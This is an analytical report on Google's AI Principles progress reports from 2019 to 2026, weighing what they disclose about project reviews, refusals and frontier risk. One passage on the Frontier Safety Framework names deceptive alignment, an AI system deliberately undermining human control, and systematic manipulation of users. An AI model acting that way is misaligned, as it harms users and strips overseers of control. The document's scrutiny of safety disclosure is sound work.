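# Google's Annual AI Principles and Responsible AI Progress Reports as Safety Disclosure

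## What Google's yearly AI reports are, and three questions to ask of them

Google has published a yearly report on its handling of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. Each report describes how the company applies its AI Principles, the rules it issued for its own AI work in June 2018. The reports cover staff training, internal project reviews, research and tools, and work with governments and other outside bodies. Editions up to 2023 were titled "AI Principles Progress Update", with small variations. The two editions since then, from February 2025 and February 2026, are titled "Responsible AI Progress Report".

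Google writes these reports about itself and chooses what to put in them. They give a continuous seven-year account of how Google claims to manage the risks of its AI work, but readers have to judge how much each statement proves.

### The AI Principles of June 2018

The Principles followed a protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's machine-vision technology to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the work in April 2018 (AI Business, 2018), and more than 4,000 had done so by June (Digital Trends, *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*). Some employees resigned, and Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract when it ran out in 2019 (Digital Watch, *Google outlines AI principles*).

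Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the Principles on the company's blog on 7 June 2018, calling them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They begin with seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be made available for uses that fit the other objectives.

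Google then named four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

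The ban on harmful technologies had an exception. Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on weapons depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", and Google added that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Someone at Google therefore had to decide what counted as a substantial benefit or a principal purpose. Google makes these decisions in internal assessments called AI Principles reviews, and much of what outsiders can learn about them comes from the yearly reports. Google applied the 2018 text in every edition up to 2023, then rewrote it in February 2025.

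### The documents and their numbering

Google's yearly series began with *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), followed by *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) and *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). In May 2024 Google published a different kind of paper, *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), which describes a four-phase process for developing AI. The yearly reports resumed under a new name with *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and *Progress Report* (2026).

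| Title | Date | Numbered pages, where known |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update | 2019 | 19+ |
| AI Principles 2020 Progress update | 2020 | – |
| 2021 AI Principles Progress Update | 2021 | 17+ |
| 2022 AI Principles Progress Update | 2022 | 39+ |
| AI Principles Progress Update 2023 | 2023 | 49 |
| End-to-end responsibility: A lifecycle approach to AI | May 2024 | 23 |
| Responsible AI Progress Report | February 2025 | – |
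| Responsible AI Progress Report | February 2026 | 16 |

A plus sign means the number is the page where the end notes begin, so the document is at least that long. The 2023 report's 49 pages include a nine-page appendix, mostly about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

By Google's own count, the eight documents make up seven editions. In *Responsible AI*, the Google managers Croak and Gennai (2023) called the 2022 update the company's fourth. Google called the 2023 update the "5th edition" and, in a February 2025 blog post also titled *Responsible AI*, called that month's report its "6th annual" one. This numbering works only if the May 2024 paper is left out. Google's wording in that paper supports leaving it out, since the company wrote that it had published an annual report "for five years" and that the new paper built on those efforts. People understandably count the paper anyway, because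 Google filed it on its website as a 2024 "update", much as it filed the reports before and after. Richardson and King (2026) gave no edition number when they announced the latest report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, but by the same count it is the seventh.

The years in the titles are also confusing. On its blog, Google calls the report published in February 2025 the 2024 report, after the year it covers, but calls the one published in February 2026 the 2026 report, although it mostly covers 2025. No edition is therefore labeled 2025, and "Google's 2024 report" could mean either the lifecycle paper or the edition published nine months later. Citing by month of publication avoids the problem. Google's *Reports* web page has entries up to 2026 but lists only the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions of the series.

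Google has also changed how it describes the series. In 2019 it had the modest aim of pointing practitioners to technical work and giving a general audience a sense of "the breadth of our activity". By 2023 it was offering "consistent transparency into how we put our principles into practice", and in the February 2025 post it wrote that it had published "an annual transparency report since 2019". A list of activities can show breadth, but a transparency report ought to let readers see something the company might have preferred to keep to itself. Because Google applied that description to the whole series, it is fair to hold even the early editions to this standard.

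### Frontier risk and the Frontier Safety Framework

Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the AI system. Google's policy for detecting and handling it is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), which Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first published in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model that reaches a CCL could pose a severe risk without protective measures, so the developer has to test for the capability and have protections ready. The second version, published in February 2025, added recommendations on where to guard models most heavily against theft, a procedure for preventing misuse of critical capabilities in released systems, and an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous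 system deliberately undermines human control. Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, which the OECD (the intergovernmental economic organisation) publishes, describes separate CCLs for misuse and for deceptive alignment. A further version in September 2025 added a CCL for harmful manipulation, which covers a model's ability to manipulate users systematically and substantially in conversation, where someone could misuse that ability to cause harm on a severe scale.

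Google describes the FSF as a complement to its older safety practices, and the 2018 Principles show why Google needed one. In their safety objective, Google promises caution and testing in general terms to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm." The objective doesn't distinguish a chatbot that gives offensive answers from a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Three questions for each edition

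**How much does the edition contain about frontier risk?** A good measure is the number of passages on frontier risk that name a severe harm, state a threshold, describe a test or give a result. Page counts don't help, because an edition can have dozens of pages on fairness, privacy and staff training. A passage is a paragraph, list item or boxed case, and it counts once even if it does several of these things. A research paper's title alone does not count, because the substance is in the paper. Passages on deepfakes, biased translations or offensive answers do not count either, because the FSF is not meant for those harms, though they can be serious.

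Applying the rule takes some judgement in borderline cases. "We will develop strong safety practices" plainly fails. Google's remark to the OECD that some CCLs "can indicate heightened risk of severe harm from misuse" barely passes, because it discloses that thresholds exist but not where any of them are set. The kind of passage therefore matters as much as the number of passages. A named harm shows what the company is worried about, and a threshold shows when it thinks it would have to act. A test result discloses more than either, because it could be unfavourable.

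A low score also has innocent explanations. The editions up to 2023 came out before the FSF existed, so no one should expect a CCL in them, although Google could still have named harms and tests. Google can also fairly reply that detailed results belong in its reports on single models. If so, a low score shows that the yearly report is the wrong place to look for frontier testing, not that Google failed to do it.

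**Does the edition give activity counts, outcome counts, or both?** Activity counts measure how much work people did, such as the number of reviews or tests. Outcome counts measure what that work led to, such as the number of projects that reviewers changed, delayed or refused.

An invented example shows the difference. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each announce that they carried out 500 reviews this year. At Alder, reviewers required changes to 90 projects, delayed 20 and refused 5, so that 115 of the 500, or 23%, came out differently because of the review. At Birch, reviewers approved all 500 exactly as the teams had submitted them. The announcements are identical, and a reader has no means of telling a working brake from a rubber stamp. (None of these figures describes Google, which did happen to report "more than 500" reviews in its 2023 update.)

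Outcome counts can have more than one explanation. Birch's teams may have dropped their worst ideas before review, in which case its lack of refusals would be a good sign, and Alder's five refusals might reflect strict reviewers or reckless engineers. The counts also depend on what a company treats as one review. In 2019 Google's reviewers considered an academic paper on synthetic speech as well as commercial products, and each would add one to the total. Still, Alder's figures are more useful than the bare total of 500 because an outsider can use them to ask sensible questions and compare one year with the next.

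Google's reports also include case studies of what its reviewers decided about particular projects. These are outcomes, and some are informative. Because Google chooses the cases, they can show that a review sometimes changes a project, but not how often.

**Could an outsider check the claim?** Some claims in the series are easy to check. Google reported in 2019 that Google Translate now offered both feminine and masculine translations for certain words, such as "surgeon" from English into French, and anyone with a browser could try it. Other claims cite an outside evaluation. The February 2025 report includes a "mature" rating for Google Cloud's AI from a third-party evaluator, which Google had earlier identified as the cybersecurity firm Coalfire, so a reader can at least find out what Coalfire examined and against which standard. Other claims can't be checked from outside. Google also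 reported in 2019 that it had reviewed "hundreds" of AI-related projects in a year, which may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company can count them.

In a note at the end of its 2023 update, Google called its model safety strategy and classifiers (the filters that catch harmful content) highly confidential, and warned that publishing the details could expose users and the wider public to security risks. This is a persuasive reason to withhold a description of how a filter works, which an attacker could use, but a much less persuasive one for withholding the number of projects that reviewers refused, which would not help an attacker. Even where secrecy is justified, a company can let an independent party check the published report against its records, using stated criteria, and publish a conclusion. Auditors call this assurance, and it would let readers rely on a figure like "hundreds"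 without seeing the confidential files.

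## The 2019 and 2020 reports: hundreds of reviews, six examples

Google first reported on its AI Principles reviews in a December 2018 blog post, six months after it issued the Principles. It had completed more than 100 reviews by then and described the results in rough terms. Most of the projects fitted the Principles. As an example, Google cited Cloud AutoML, a set of tools customers use to train their own models, to which it had added guidelines on inclusive machine learning. Google changed some other projects, including research on visual speech recognition (software that reads lips), to make clear how the technology could assist people and which limitations made it hard to misuse. In "a small number" of cases it held a product back. The one it named was a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let other companies build facial recognition into their own software.

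Google gave no figures for any of this except the total, but its account does show that more than half of the projects passed and a few did not. The 2019 and 2020 reports lack even this rough count of outcomes. Nearly everything they disclose about the results of reviews comes from six case studies, three in each report.

### The facial recognition decision

Google also announced the facial recognition decision that month in a post about its AI work in Asia. Engadget, in *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018), quoted the company as saying that Google Cloud had done this "unlike some other companies". VentureBeat reported that Amazon, a rival, had already supplied its image analysis service, Rekognition, to police in Orlando and a sheriff's office in Oregon. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition on photographs of members of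 Congress, the software wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots, though Amazon disputes the accuracy of the test. The ACLU's *Comment on Google's Commitment Not to Sell a Facial Recognition Surveillance Product* called the decision "a strong first step" and promised to keep up the pressure on Google.

Google described its decision on facial recognition more firmly over time. In 2018 the company was waiting until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". By mid-2020 it claimed to be the first major company to have decided against selling general-purpose facial recognition, and it dated that decision to "several years ago". It had announced the decision only about eighteen months earlier, though it may have made it privately before then. In the 2020 edition Google added that it had decided in 2018 to sell facial recognition in a few well-defined situations,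 so the ban always allowed exceptions.

Outsiders can partly check this decision, because Google Cloud's catalogue would list a general-purpose product sold publicly but not a private contract.

### How a review worked

In the December 2018 post, Google described three groups of reviewers. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, did the daily work and the first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technology and its applications. A council of senior executives, which Google later named the Advanced Technology Review Council, took the hardest cases and those affecting several products. In the 2019 edition, Google added that the senior experts had authority to make launch decisions.

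The 2020 report describes in more detail how a case moved through review. Any employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. Reviewers also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for risky projects. The central team then chose the relevant Principles, looked for similar past cases, consulted specialists and recommended changes. According to Google, leaders signed off on the agreed changes, which became part of the product's development plan. If the central team could not settle a case, the executive council could order significant changes or stop the project.

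Google Cloud also had its own review process, because selling AI to other companies raises different problems from running a consumer product. One body, with a fixed quorum, reviewed custom deals. A separate committee met regularly to review Cloud products in development, and members of the central team attended to keep decisions consistent.

The central team used past decisions to guide later ones. It kept a library of case studies, looked for patterns in them and revisited them as new solutions appeared. Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares this to case law. The comparison is useful but limited, because courts generally publish their judgments, so lawyers can argue from them and critics can point out departures from precedent, whereas Google's library is internal. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers treated similar projects alike, and they have to rely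 on the cases Google chooses to release.

Speech synthesis is the only area where readers can trace a precedent from start to finish. Google reviewed one research paper in 2019, then several more speech projects, and the executive council eventually set a company-wide rule.

### The six published cases

All six projects went ahead in some form. For three of them Google also reported holding something back.

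| Case | Edition | What Google released | What Google withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive text-to-speech | 2019 | Research paper | Code and models |
| Cloud AI Hub | 2019 | Product, with rules on content | – |
| Gender in Google Translate | 2019 | Feminine and masculine translations | – |
| Face Match | 2020 | Feature, switched off by default | – |
| Celebrity Recognition | 2020 | Tool for vetted media companies | General availability |
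| Deepfake detection | 2020 | Research paper | Model |

**Adaptive text-to-speech.** Google researchers had written a paper on a system that learns speech from a large amount of data once, then adapts to a new context with much less. The system could help people who lose their voices through illness or surgery, but it could also help someone imitate a particular person to deceive others or get past a voice-activated lock. Reviewers also asked whether some ages, accents or genders would be easier to copy.

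The reviewers concluded that the potential for misuse was limited because the system needed better recordings than a person could collect from the internet, and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. Google approved the paper but said it did not plan to release the models, or code for building such models from arbitrary recordings. Both reasons depended on what the technology could do at the time, so the conclusion would need revisiting.

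The later company-wide rule on speech synthesis kept the same division. Google's mid-2020 post described how senior technical and business leads weighed easier product interfaces and accessibility against impersonation, defamation and media manipulation. They approved speech synthesis for Google's products on condition that users consented and the devices had privacy and security protections. They did not approve open-sourcing the models. This is the clearest refusal in either edition, and Google's stated reason was that someone might use the models to make harmful deepfakes.

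A Google researcher working with the University of California, Berkeley found five types of attack against a leading detector of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The researcher asked for a review before publishing because the findings could teach forgers how to avoid detection, though they could also help other teams build stronger detectors. Reviewers approved the paper, and the researchers presented it at a workshop on media forensics, but Google did not release the model they had used. Outsiders can read the paper and judge how much it reveals to forgers.

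**Cloud AI Hub** was a hosted library of ready-made AI components, many of them from organisations outside Google. Reviewers worried that Google could not easily check all that material against its Principles. In response, the product team designed ways for users to rate and curate the models and planned a reputation system. Google also promised to remove problematic content and wrote special terms of service, and the Hub launched. Several of these safeguards were still plans or promises when Google described them, and Google did not report in the 2020 edition how much content it had removed.

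**Gender in Google Translate.** Translate used to offer one translation even where both a masculine and a feminine form were correct, and it tended to make doctors male and nurses female. Google's engineers built a system to recognise such queries, produce both forms and check them before display. At first this worked for single words from English into four languages, and for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. It is an odd case to include among reviews, because Translate was already in use and nobody had to decide whether to launch it. In the overview of the 2019 report, Google promised "two project review cases", but the body contains three. Google may have added Translate late, but it did not explain the mismatch.

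Face Match lets the Nest Hub Max, a smart home display, recognise members of a household and show each of them their own settings. Reviewers were concerned that a camera that recognises faces could feel intrusive at home and could work less well for women and people of colour. Google left the feature off by default, had the device do the matching itself after set-up, let users delete their face data, and repeatedly tested the model for gender and skin tone bias. Buyers could check the default setting but could not assess the bias tests, because Google published neither the error rates nor the standard it used to decide that the model was good enough.

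### Celebrity Recognition and the outside assessment

Celebrity Recognition is the best documented of the six, because an outside organisation wrote about it separately. Media companies wanted software that could find famous people in their film archives. Google saw that the software could also be used for surveillance, so it commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that advises companies. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) is a four-page executive summary. Google paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control.

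BSR identified some risks that are not obvious. There is no agreed definition of a celebrity, so a database could include children. Famous people can be vulnerable, for example if they agreed to the use of their image without understanding the consequences, or if they attract hatred for their religion or sexuality. BSR also warned that governments may demand the removal of footage of politically active celebrities once they know that media companies can search their archives for a person.

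BSR set out recommendations and, beside several of them, what Google intended to do:

- Google would limit the tool, through its terms of service, to professionally filmed material that the customer owned or had consent to use.
- It would include only people whose main profession involves seeking public attention.
- Celebrities could ask Google to remove them from the database.
- Google would vet customers, who had to work in entertainment, media or sport and declare an acceptable use.

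Because Google would have little insight into how customers used the tool, BSR also recommended regular discussions with them about real uses and possible misuse, as well as guidance and training. BSR recorded no response from Google to these recommendations. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019), published on BSR's website on launch day, lists the recommendations Google adopted, and these are not among them. The adopted measures mostly control who gets the tool and on what terms, whereas the discussions would have helped Google learn how customers used it.

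Google launched the product on 30 October 2019. In *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, Barnes and Schwartz (2019) described a fixed list of thousands of actors and athletes to which customers could not add anyone, even for private use. A customer who could add faces would have had something close to the general-purpose product that Google had decided not to sell.

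BSR's published summary differs from Google's account on one point. In its 2020 report, Google listed "grievance mechanisms" among the BSR recommendations that its product team had adopted. In the summary, BSR addressed that recommendation to media companies, presuming that celebrities would find it easier to complain to them than to Google. The full assessment, which is not public, may contain a similar recommendation for Google.

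The 2020 edition also does not mention some of the assessment's limits. BSR did not examine the tool's performance data, which went through a separate process, so its favourable conclusion does not cover whether the software misidentified people of some races more often than others. BSR raised that possibility as an industry-wide risk. Google mentioned "extensive fairness testing" but published no results from it in the edition.

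In *Respecting rights*, Google credited the assessment with building human rights expertise in several of its teams and encouraging product managers to think about such problems in a new way. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights noted in *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices* (2024) that Google had published an assessment of a celebrity recognition algorithm, and argued that its targeted advertising systems, which affect billions of people, deserved the same scrutiny. The criticism is a good one, because the amount of detail in the published cases depends on what Google is willing to publish, not on how many people are affected. Google Cloud deprecated the image version of the celebrity tool on 16 September 2024 and shut it down a year later. Its *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* lists the same dates for the video version.

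### Three cases out of hundreds

Google reported in both editions that it had reviewed "hundreds" of AI-related projects, and it published three cases in each. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, those three cases are between 0.3% (3 ÷ 900) and 1.5% (3 ÷ 200) of each edition's total. The proportion is the same for both editions combined, with six cases out of 400 to 1,800.

Google also chose the cases to illustrate the "considerations and trade-offs" in its reviews, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate from them.

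Readers could have learned little about how often Google refused projects even if the six examples had been chosen at random. If Google refused 20% of all projects outright, the chance that six random cases would include no refusal is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The refusal rate would have to reach about 39% before that chance fell to one in twenty.

The vague totals also make it impossible to see a trend. Google issued the 2019 edition a year after the Principles, while the 2020 edition lists research papers from as late as October 2020, so its "hundreds" of reviews may cover sixteen months or more. But the 2020 edition counts reviews "since our last update", which could instead mean since the mid-2020 blog post, a much shorter period. The number of reviews may have doubled or halved between the two editions.

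Google was more exact about other things. In 2019 it counted 79 research papers and 12 new open-source tools. For a grant programme called the AI Impact Challenge, it reported 2,602 applications from 119 countries and 20 winners, a success rate of about 0.8%. It did not publish how many proposals went through AI Principles review and how many were approved, although it could have done so in one more sentence.

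### The outside council that never met

In its December 2018 post, Google promised an external advisory group to complement its internal reviewers. On 26 March 2019, Google's head of global affairs named eight people to the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). They included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former American deputy secretary of state and several computer scientists. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to consider some of the hardest questions under the Principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

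Two of the appointments were immediately controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, a sensitive choice less than a year after the Maven protests. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his seat on 30 March. By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The number of employees eventually reached 2,476, according to Segal's *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) for the Council on Foreign Relations. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to the original post, the company said the council could not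 work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Some outside experts thought the plan was weak regardless of who the members were. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute argued that such boards need public accountability and real authority, because otherwise outsiders can't distinguish "a moral compass" from "another rubber stamp". Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body that could refuse projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products. These are strong objections to treating ATEAC as a check on Google's decisions, but it might still have been useful for disclosure, since the planned summary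 would have shown readers what outsiders thought of some of Google's hardest cases.

Google mentioned the episode in a single paragraph on page 11 of the 2019 edition, but left out the council's name, its members and the employees' letter. The company wrote that it had "considered" an external advisory council and that problems became clear after it announced the plan. "Considered" is an understatement, since Google had named eight members and the first meeting was due the month after the announcement. The paragraph is franker about the cause than the April note was, though. Google admitted that it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed, what its role was, or how the company would use its advice.

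In the 2020 edition, Google neither mentioned the council nor announced a replacement with the same task. It described a new Equitable AI Research Roundtable, where academics and leaders of community non-profits met with Google quarterly. The roundtable brought in outside views on fairness, and Google credited it with shaping its decision-making frameworks, but it is not a panel for contested review cases.

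### An incident left out, and no frontier risk

Google's choice of examples also affects which failures readers hear about. In April 2020, *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reported that Google's image recognition service, Cloud Vision, had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned person's hand a "gun". In a similar picture of a light-skinned person, the label was "electronic device". Google apologised and updated the software. The 2020 edition, published some months later, highlighted Google's work against racial bias and mentioned Cloud Vision several times but left out this incident. An account of how the error got past testing would have been more informative than a fourth successful case.

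Neither edition contains a passage on frontier risk. The worst harms in the case studies are impersonation, deepfakes and surveillance. The research lists include papers on adversarial attacks and on safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but only by title. In fairness, Google was reviewing speech synthesis and photo libraries, not general-purpose models that could plausibly help someone build a weapon. Such models were beginning to appear, though. In the 2020 edition, Google reported that OpenAI had adopted model cards, a format Google researchers had proposed for short public documents on a model's purpose and limits. The end note links to OpenAI's card for its large language model GPT-3.

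## The 2021 and 2022 reports: committees, refusals and the rule on large language models

The 2021 edition has fewer examples of reviewed projects than the two before it, but in one of them Google turned away paying customers. In the same edition, Google announced an internal rule on large language models, the general-purpose text systems that now run chatbots. In the 2022 edition, Google said it was not releasing an image generator because of the generator's faults. The two editions therefore contain better evidence that reviews could stop a project, though Google still did not count how often they did.

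### Who could refuse a project

In 2021 Google sorted its reviewers into three tiers: specialists inside product teams, review bodies such as the central Responsible Innovation team and Cloud's product and deal committees, and an executive council, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). The most useful new detail is that Cloud's deal committee consists of four senior executives, who must all agree on every decision.

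Requiring unanimity can make a committee much stricter. Suppose each of the four members has a 10% chance of objecting to a doubtful deal, independently of the others. At least one will object about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If holding up a deal took two objections, it would happen only about 5% of the time. But Google's rule also requires unanimity to refuse a deal, so a single objector could only force the committee to keep talking or escalate it. Google did not report how often members disagreed.

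*At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022) gives the committees' internal nicknames, "Iced Tea" for products and "Lemonaid" for custom deals. According to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report based on interviews with company executives, Lemonaid had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers, but Google's figure is four. Outsiders can't tell who had a vote. The other members may only have advised, since Google mentioned colleagues who "help inform" the discussions, or Google may have shrunk the committee between 2020 and late 2021.

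### The creditworthiness refusal

Google had regarded credit scoring as a fairness concern since 2017. The main events, according to the 2021 edition and Reuters, were:

1. In 2019, Cloud's product committee considered building a product to assess creditworthiness. It concluded that a system built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender, race or other characteristics, contrary to the AI Principle on unfair bias.
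2. In mid-2020, the committee looked at the question again and confirmed its decision.
3. During 2020, the deal committee considered several customers' proposals for custom credit systems and declined "many of these". One came from a financial firm in September, and the committee voted unanimously against it in October after weeks of discussion.
4. Google Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks. The pause was still in force when Google published the 2021 edition.

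The product committee's two refusals evidently did not bind the deal committee, which judged each proposal on its particular use. A customer could therefore ask for a custom version of something Google had already decided not to sell as a product, until the Cloud-wide pause ruled that out.

This case is stronger evidence than a launch with safeguards, such as Face Match on the Nest Hub Max. Product teams often add safeguards for their own reasons, including avoiding complaints, so a company whose reviewers approved everything could still publish several stories of that kind. It would have much more trouble producing a refusal like this one, which requires giving up revenue. Euronews reported that Google's cloud unit expected AI-based credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. Google also gave a specific reason that others can assess, which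 is that a system trained on past lending data may repeat the discrimination in them.

The market estimate was Google's own forecast for the whole industry, not the value of the deals it declined. Commercial prudence may also have contributed to the refusals, because a biased credit system would have been a liability for Google as well as for borrowers. Bill Foster, an American congressman who had held hearings on algorithms in financial services, told Reuters that technology firms might deliberately stay out of sensitive areas "until there are clear rules of road". Google also referred only to "many of these" proposals, without disclosing how many it received or what happened to the rest.

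The refusal was also conditional. In the policy it circulated to staff, the committee told salespeople that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit applications once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. Setting such a condition is reasonable, but Google published no test for deciding when the research was sufficient.

As with facial recognition, outsiders could check Google Cloud's public catalogue but not its private deals. Reuters did obtain a named executive's description of the vote, but neither it nor Google named the customer.

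### Refusals missing from the 2021 edition

Google made several other refusals in this period that would have strengthened the 2021 edition, but left them out.

In 2020, the ATRC held back new services that read people's emotions. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so inferring emotions could be insensitive. In 2021, Cloud's product committee reviewed a service, on sale since 2015, that sorted photographs of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Google's 2021 report mentioned only that the company was getting more review requests about "affective technologies" and was piloting guidelines for them.

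In a mid-2021 blog post, Google disclosed that reviewers had decided not to release models that create photorealistic faces, because people could use them to make deepfakes for misinformation. The post also describes a research team's request for a review of a set of 100,000 images labelled with people's perceived gender and age range. The labels were sensitive, but researchers needed them to measure bias, so reviewers approved the release on condition that the team published a document explaining the data's limitations. Neither case is in the edition.

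Kahn reported a fourth refusal in January 2022. A customer had wanted software to estimate the stress of callers to its support centres from their breathing and tone of voice. Andrew Moore, then Google Cloud's head of AI, said Google declined because the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too great. Moore also said Google was wary of building software that checks whether factory workers are wearing safety equipment, because managers could use it against union organisers and a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents.

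| What Google declined | Who decided | Where it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Cloud's two committees, 2019–2020 | Euronews, then the 2021 edition |
| New emotion-reading services | ATRC, 2020 | Euronews |
| Release of synthetic-face models | Reviewers, 2020–2021 | Google's mid-2021 post |
| Detecting callers' stress | Google Cloud, date not given | Kahn |

The 2021 edition mentioned one of these four. That would be an odd choice if Google picked examples only to look good, which suggests that the yearly reports were incomplete for more ordinary reasons, such as length.

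Rights activists told Reuters that internal committees cannot be truly independent, and that a company should not act alone in making decisions with broad consequences for society. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought that transparent, independent company committees could be the best solution but were not realistic. Google and the other companies interviewed replied that they would welcome clear regulation, as long as it was flexible enough to keep up with new technology.

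### The rule on large language models

In 2021 the ATRC reviewed the development of large language models. It decided that research could "continue cautiously" but that no such model should launch "without a full AI Principles review".

The rule on large language models was an early commitment on general-purpose models, made about a year before ChatGPT. It was also the only part of the edition that Google could visibly break, by launching a language model without a review.

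In practice, an outsider could check only half of it. Anyone can see a launch, but the reviews are internal. Google also left the key terms undefined:

- "Large" has no threshold, such as a number of parameters or an amount of computing power.
- "Launch" could mean a public product, a limited trial or a component inside an existing service.
- "Full" implies that there are lesser reviews, but Google did not explain the difference.

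Google already used a language model called BERT in Google Search, and in the 2021 edition it announced plans to add a newer model, the Multitask Unified Model (MUM), which handles text, images and video. Google described the checks before MUM's deployment as an analysis of gains and losses in search quality, including checks for "unexpected or concerning performance". It did not mention an AI Principles review or explain whether the rule on large language models covered MUM.

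The 2022 edition has the first evidence of how Google applied the rule. Google reported that LaMDA, its language model for conversation, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews. The ATRC reviewed it twice that year and chose to put testing and guardrails ahead of "speeding the technology to market". Google let members of the public try LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, an online space for experimental applications. AI Test Kitchen alone required several reviews.

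Eleven is the most exact review count in the first four editions, and it makes it hard to believe that Google released LaMDA to the public without examining it. However, the figure only measures activity. Google mentioned concerns about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in the software, but did not link any concern to a particular review or describe what reviewers required. Eleven reviews might mean that reviewers kept finding problems, or that each new feature needed a separate form. The launch of Bard in 2023 was a harder test of the rule.

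### "A prominent researcher left Google"

A few pages before the rule on language models, Google described what it had changed "after a prominent researcher left Google in the past year". The researcher was Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team until December 2020. Google did not name her or explain why she left. She and the company had disagreed over a paper on the risks of large language models.

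The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) gives Gebru's account. Google asked her to retract the paper, which she had submitted to a conference, or at least remove the names of its Google authors. She asked Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, to explain, and said that without further discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period. She also emailed an internal group for women in AI research, criticising the company's diversity efforts. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes that email, in which she objected to receiving feedback on the paper through a confidential document sent to human resources. By her account, Google dismissed her the next day.

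Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that she had threatened to leave unless Google met certain conditions. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that Google would "accept and respect her decision to resign". Dean also criticised the paper, arguing that its authors had ignored relevant research, including recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased, and had allowed only a day for internal review before submitting it.

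Much of the disagreement is about timing. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but on her own terms and at a later date. An account reposted by the University of Pittsburgh quotes Kacholia's reply that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". Google's 2021 edition uses the word "left", which is accurate on either version because it covers both resignation and dismissal.

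MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft of the paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The draft covers four kinds of risk:

- Training large models uses a great deal of energy and money, which favours rich organisations.
- The training data are too large to audit, so racist and sexist language can get in unnoticed.
- Research on ever larger models may draw effort away from systems that could achieve real understanding or learn from smaller, better-chosen data.
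- Convincing text can fool people, for example as misinformation about an election.

The magazine also found evidence against Dean's criticisms. The draft had 128 references and did mention research on reducing models' size, cost and bias, though its authors judged that work insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean replied to such doubts, in effect, that Google wanted its internal reviews to be as rigorous as those of academic journals. The evidence does not settle Google's motive, but it makes the published reasons look incomplete.

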